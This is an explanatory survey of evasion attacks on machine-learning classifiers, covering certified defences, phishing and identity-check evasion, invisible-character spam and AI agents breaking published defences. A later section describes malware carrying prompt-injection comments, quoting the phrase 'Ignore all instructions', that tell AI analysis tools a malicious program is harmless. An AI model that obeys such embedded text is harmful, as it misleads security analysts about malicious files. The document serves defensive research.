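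In an earlier version of the study, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the necessary form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. It therefore failed on most of the defences before it began the attack itself, while dealing with unfamiliar code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

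These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. A successful attack in the benchmark also doesn't settle whether the defence is sound, because the researchers sometimes had to simplify a defence or guess its best settings. But an agent that could break most real defences would help designers find weaknesses in their own before publication.

### Randomized smoothing

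Certified defences try to end the cycle of defence and attack with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing is the most widely applicable kind, because it works with almost any network. A program adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common class. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for the certified radius, the L2 distance within which this answer can't change:

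r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative normal distribution. The winning class has a share of at least p₁ among all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up has a share of at most p₂. The program can only estimate these shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a road-sign image has p₁ = 0.9 for "stop" and p₂ = 0.1 for "yield". Then Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the image leaves the old and new distributions of noisy copies largely overlapping, so the shares can't change quickly. A perturbation of size 0.3 could at worst lower the share for "stop" from 90% to 75%. One of size 0.64 could lower it to 50% and raise the share for "yield"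 to 50%.

A radius of 0.64 is small. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it rules out every attack that changes each value by up to 2.9 brightness levels, well short of the usual test limit of 8. Covering 8 levels would need a radius of 1.74. Even if the network gave 10,000 noisy copies the same label, they could support a radius of only about 1.60 at 99.9% confidence. More noise gives a larger radius if each label's share of the noisy copies stays the same, but it also hides more of the picture, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the brightness range.

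Other certified methods calculate how far a perturbation could move the values in each layer of the network. They need special training, and the computation required grows with the size of the network. One five-layer model on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8 levels. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so a stronger attack could lower that figure by at most 0.40 percentage points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

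### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet provide security, and may harm it by giving users false confidence. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, not that the answer is right or that the input is untampered, so even an adversarial example can be certified. A classifier that gave every input the same class, with a fixed share of 75%, would be useless but certified everywhere.

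They also point out that a certificate covers only one kind of change. An L2 certificate, for example, guarantees little about a rotated image. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker who sees a certificate learns where adversarial examples cannot be and has less space to search.

Their central point is correct, but the certificate still has some value. If a received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker could have moved it by at most 0.5, the original image would have got the same label. The attack therefore can't have changed the label, though the label may still be wrong. On a labelled test set, certificates also give a minimum accuracy under any attack within the limit. Both uses assume that the attacker stays within the limit.

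Cullen and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They accept this, but think that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. The second is that certification is still basic research for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. They reply that companies may pass the claims on to people who do not know those limits. Both replies are arguments about how people will behave, and the paper includes no data on whether certificates have made anyone careless.

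The limit is a more concrete problem for the objects in earlier sections, because they can change an image by far more than it allows. For example, if a sticker covers 5% of a 224 by 224 colour image and changes every value beneath it by half the brightness range, the change has an L2 size of about 43, nearly 70 times the radius in the road-sign example.

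## How much evasion attacks matter in practice

Researchers agree that evasion attacks work in the laboratory, but they disagree about how much harm the attacks do outside it. Sceptics argue that few real attackers need the small, carefully computed changes found in most research papers, because easier tricks also get past classifiers. Others answer that evasion is routine in fraud and spam, and that some products have weak points where a computed attack would be worth the effort. Part of the disagreement is over the term "evasion attack", which can mean either a computed change within a small limit or any input designed to mislead a model.

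### Attackers who can make visible changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that someone would have to attack with changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Yet nearly all the defence papers they surveyed, well over fifty, assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had done much to start this line of research.

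Real attackers often don't need to keep their changes subtle. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write it from scratch instead of altering an existing message. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. A subtle change sometimes helps, for example by keeping the attack unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't manage one can still try an obvious one.

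Gilmer and colleagues also compared published attacks with cruder ways to reach the same goal. Designing stickers for a stop sign takes expertise, and the stickers may not transfer to the model in the car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and hides it from every car. Designers of self-driving cars must already prepare for missing signs, because wind blows some down. Similarly, a person who has to get past a guard as well as a camera would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with Sharif's patterned glasses.

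A defence against small changes may not help against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel by drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. They knew nothing about the model's parameters and typically needed six queries to find a line that caused a mistake. When they instead altered the background of the digits without limit, the classifier got every image wrong. People could still read the digits in both tests.

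In the simplest attack in their paper, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Most defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on such inputs. The paper includes Goodfellow's disagreement with his co-authors on this point. He thought that the number of errors on random test data mattered less for security than whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and carry them over to other models. Gradient attacks produce errors with these properties.

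The paper describes attacks on spam filters and malware detectors as widespread, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that evasion is a minor problem. It argues that a small perturbation limit describes most attackers poorly.

### Blurred logos on phishing pages

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked at what attackers do to a classifier in daily use. A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. When the model is uncertain about a page, an analyst examines it. The researchers studied these pages and collected 100 that seemed to evade the model.

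None of the tricks required computing a gradient. MITRE's record of the case, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, lists 25 uses of an altered style for the company's name, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. Some pages left out the logo or stretched it, and three used masking. The record's counts add up to 147, so many pages probably combined several tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues say people have known these methods for decades.

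The 100 pages are good evidence of which tricks attackers use, but not of how often attackers use them. NIST's 2025 taxonomy says the researchers found the pages among 4,600 uncertain samples, while the researchers' own slides give about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022. According to the slides, the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and the team examined only a small subset of the rest.

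### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

Companies have mostly given these attacks low priority. At a research seminar in July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented a large survey that asked machine-learning practitioners whether they secured their models. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise their response as "Why do so?" Some industry participants at the seminar remarked that real attackers just guess.

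*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites an earlier survey in which only six of 28 companies, across 11 industries, were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Such surveys measure what companies worry about, which is weak evidence of how often anyone attacks them, and companies that don't look for evasion will seldom find it.

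Raff and colleagues think that most companies are right not to build robust models, and support this with a simple calculation. Suppose a model classifies a share A of ordinary inputs correctly, attacks make up a share p of all inputs, and making the model robust lowers its accuracy by z. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If every mistake costs the same, the two models break even when

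z = p·A.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, its accuracy falls by 0.95 percentage points when every attack succeeds. A robust version would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building.

Robust image classifiers lose much more than that. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model in the previous section is 5.82 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, and it is 73.71% accurate under attack. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7.3% of inputs are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar threshold, 7.1%, for an earlier defended network.

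The result depends heavily on how much damage a successful attack does. If it does ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the 7.3% falls to about 0.8%. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a loan by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may force him to, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. They accept that robust models make sense in some cases like this. For many other threats, they consider an attack unlikely or think that measures outside machine learning work better.

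Their claim that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training looks weak, because the measured times in the previous section suggest about five times as much for a ten-step attack.

The calculation also assumes that robust training protects against what attackers do. Attackers write a large share of the messages a spam filter receives, well above any of these thresholds. But training a filter to withstand small changes helps little against a spammer who rewrites the whole message.

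### Masks, wigs and deepfakes

Simple attempts to evade identity checks can be common when money is at stake. ID.me, a US company, verified people's identities for several states' workforce agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the last half of 2020 it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, according to NIST. People trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

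The 80,000 are attempts that ID.me noticed. The number doesn't include any that it missed, and NIST doesn't give the number that succeeded.

Most of these attempts are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because nobody slightly altered a correctly classified image. In some cases the face-matching model may even have worked correctly. If a fraudster holds up a photograph of the victim and the model recognises the victim, the failure is in the check that a live person is in front of the camera.

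### Invisible characters in phishing mail

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign that used invisible characters to get past email filters. The messages offered businesses loans and credit. The senders put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so readers saw the normal word but a program searching for that exact sequence of letters would miss it.

The characters had become well known through research on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a language model in material the model will process. Microsoft's researchers found the campaign while searching email for hidden instructions of this kind, but the messages they examined contained none.

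Their search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign reached 2.37 million messages on its busiest day and nearly stopped every weekend. The senders largely abandoned the trick after 15 May, but continued the wider campaign, which had begun before they adopted it.

The trick doesn't seem to have achieved much against Microsoft's own filter. Other layers, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. Even on the busiest day, fewer than 24,000 messages would have got past those layers. Microsoft doesn't report how the messages would have fared without the characters, so the benefit to the senders is unknown. The characters may even have made the messages easier to detect, because they almost never occur in ordinary mail, except in the flag emojis of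 England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft recommends that filters remove invisible characters before analysing the text, and treat their presence as a warning sign.

These messages fit the usual definition of an adversarial example fairly well, because the senders deliberately changed an input to mislead a filter and the result looked the same to a reader. The campaign is therefore unusually close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find in 2018. But although an invisible change helped the senders, they did not strictly need one, since spammers have long managed with visible misspellings. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that they computed the change from a model. Some of the filters may also have been keyword lists rather than trained classifiers.

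### Malware with messages for AI tools

Security analysts increasingly use language models to help examine suspicious files, and some malware authors have responded by including text meant to influence these models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes this kind of malware. Cisco Talos, the security research group that published the report, collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026.

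The earliest family included a comment telling AI tools that the program was harmless and only generated prime numbers, though the program had no code to do that. At least four other attackers or groups copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts.

In tests, the best of these techniques swayed the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, a high rate for something that takes almost no effort to add. However, the text has to be readable to have any effect, so a scanner can search for it. Fetterman recommends building analysis tools that treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

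This is prompt injection, which counts as an adversarial example only in a loose sense, because the target is a general language model without a fixed set of classes and the attackers appear to have written the text by hand. But if an analysis tool outputs only "malicious" or "harmless", fooling it has the same practical effect as evading a classifier.

### Possible attacks and common attacks

Laboratory experiments have shown that almost every kind of classifier researchers have tested can be evaded, but they can't measure how many people attempt it. Company figures are more useful for that, but they measure different things, and none includes the total needed to calculate a rate.

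ID.me counted attempts, Microsoft counted messages, and Talos counted malware samples. Microsoft linked its millions of messages to one campaign with similar sender names and shared infrastructure, so they may come from a single group. The count shows that one simple trick was used on a very large scale, but not that many spammers use it. The Talos figure is much smaller, but the copied comment is better evidence that attackers copy techniques from each other.

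There is much less evidence that real attackers use computed attacks, because researchers carried out all the tests on security products described earlier. The simple tricks on the phishing pages, in the loan emails and at ID.me suggest that evasion is common, but they don't show that attackers use the methods in most research papers.

### Fooling a model and defeating a product

A classifier is usually only one part of a product, and the other parts can catch what it misses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many slightly different inputs to see what gets through. Each layer combines machine learning with other methods. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which only a small share of activity reaches.

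A spammer also learns little from this system. Its decision depends on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so she may not know which action caused it, or whether a model was involved at all. This makes her task much harder than in the query attacks described earlier.

The phishing study is another example. The 100 pages misled the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but according to MITRE's record, other parts of the detector identified them, so the attacks failed against the product as a whole.

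When a phishing page gets past the detector, only the user can still catch it. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained hundreds of screenshots of real phishing pages that a commercial detector had not confidently identified. Most of the pages were crude. The researchers showed both crude and convincing ones to 126 people, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most participants recognised some as suspicious, but the best-made pages deceived nearly everyone, including people with computing expertise.

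A phishing page therefore does little harm if it fools the detector only because it looks nothing like the real site. Draganovic and colleagues suggest that companies should first fix the detector's mistakes on pages that also deceive people. An image change that fools the model may be useless to an attacker if it makes the page look wrong. A tiny perturbation would have an advantage because the page would still look convincing.

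Adding components to a product can make it easier to attack. In the earlier tests, a car's memory for signs made it easier to fake a sign, and Gmail's step for choosing a scanner gave attackers another component to fool.

### The cheapest way in

Attackers who want money will usually choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers tend to measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of human work.

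CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a 2021 contest in which contestants received ten phishing pages and had to get each one past seven models. They could change a page's code as long as it looked the same in a browser. An attempt succeeded if the model gave the page a probability of phishing below 0.1. Each success was worth one point, and ties went to the team with fewer queries. A complete solution took at least 70 queries, and the organisers expected it to require a few days of intense effort.

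The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing pages and detectors instead of gradient methods. The winner's attack looks almost twice as efficient by number of queries, but it may have taken much longer to produce. The order of submission is only a rough measure of effort, since a team might have started late, and the rules rewarded contestants for using fewer queries even if this took longer.

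The contest is good evidence that skilled people can evade several phishing models without computing gradients, but weaker evidence that this always takes the least work. A computed attack takes a lot of work to set up, but once an attacker has written the program, she can run it on thousands of files. It is most attractive when she has a copy of the model, can test her changes privately and has few other defenses to get past.

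Gmail's file-type model met the first two of these conditions because Google had published its parameters. Even so, Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker might try random changes instead of using gradients, and they also modelled such an attacker. They make a strong case that computed attacks can be useful against one part of a product, but they don't compare the total resources these attacks need with those needed for other ways to deliver malware.

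The balance could also change as AI systems take over the expert work. The agents that Carlini and colleagues tested could already break some published defences. If a similar agent can adapt a published attack to a new product, attacks will require less of the human time that Apruzzese and colleagues emphasise.

### What the lack of reports can show

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They wrote on their poster, however, that real attackers might compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

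The search is now several years old. When elShehaby and Matrawy wrote in May 2026 that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, they cited Apruzzese's paper and did not report a new search. The claim may still be true, but repeating it adds no evidence.

An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported. A company that loses money through a weakness in its classifier has reasons not to report it. Even an analyst who has the malicious file may not know how the attacker chose the changes. A few odd bytes could come from a gradient calculation, random trial and error, or an unrelated tool. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

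The phishing study was also limited because its pages came from the queue of cases about which the model was uncertain. A blurred logo can leave a model uncertain, but a successful computed attack could make it confident that a phishing page was harmless, and such a page would never enter the queue. The absence of computed attacks among the 100 pages is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

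Evasion techniques can go unnoticed until someone looks for them. Microsoft's filters were blocking nearly all the loan messages for other reasons, but the researchers identified the invisible characters only because they had built a search for prompt injection. Computed attacks leave no such obvious marker. A better test for them would be to collect inputs that a deployed model confidently accepted and that people later proved to be malicious, and to compare how many evade that model but not others trained for the same task. A large excess would suggest that someone designed the inputs around the model, but it would not show whether the attacker used gradients or many guesses.
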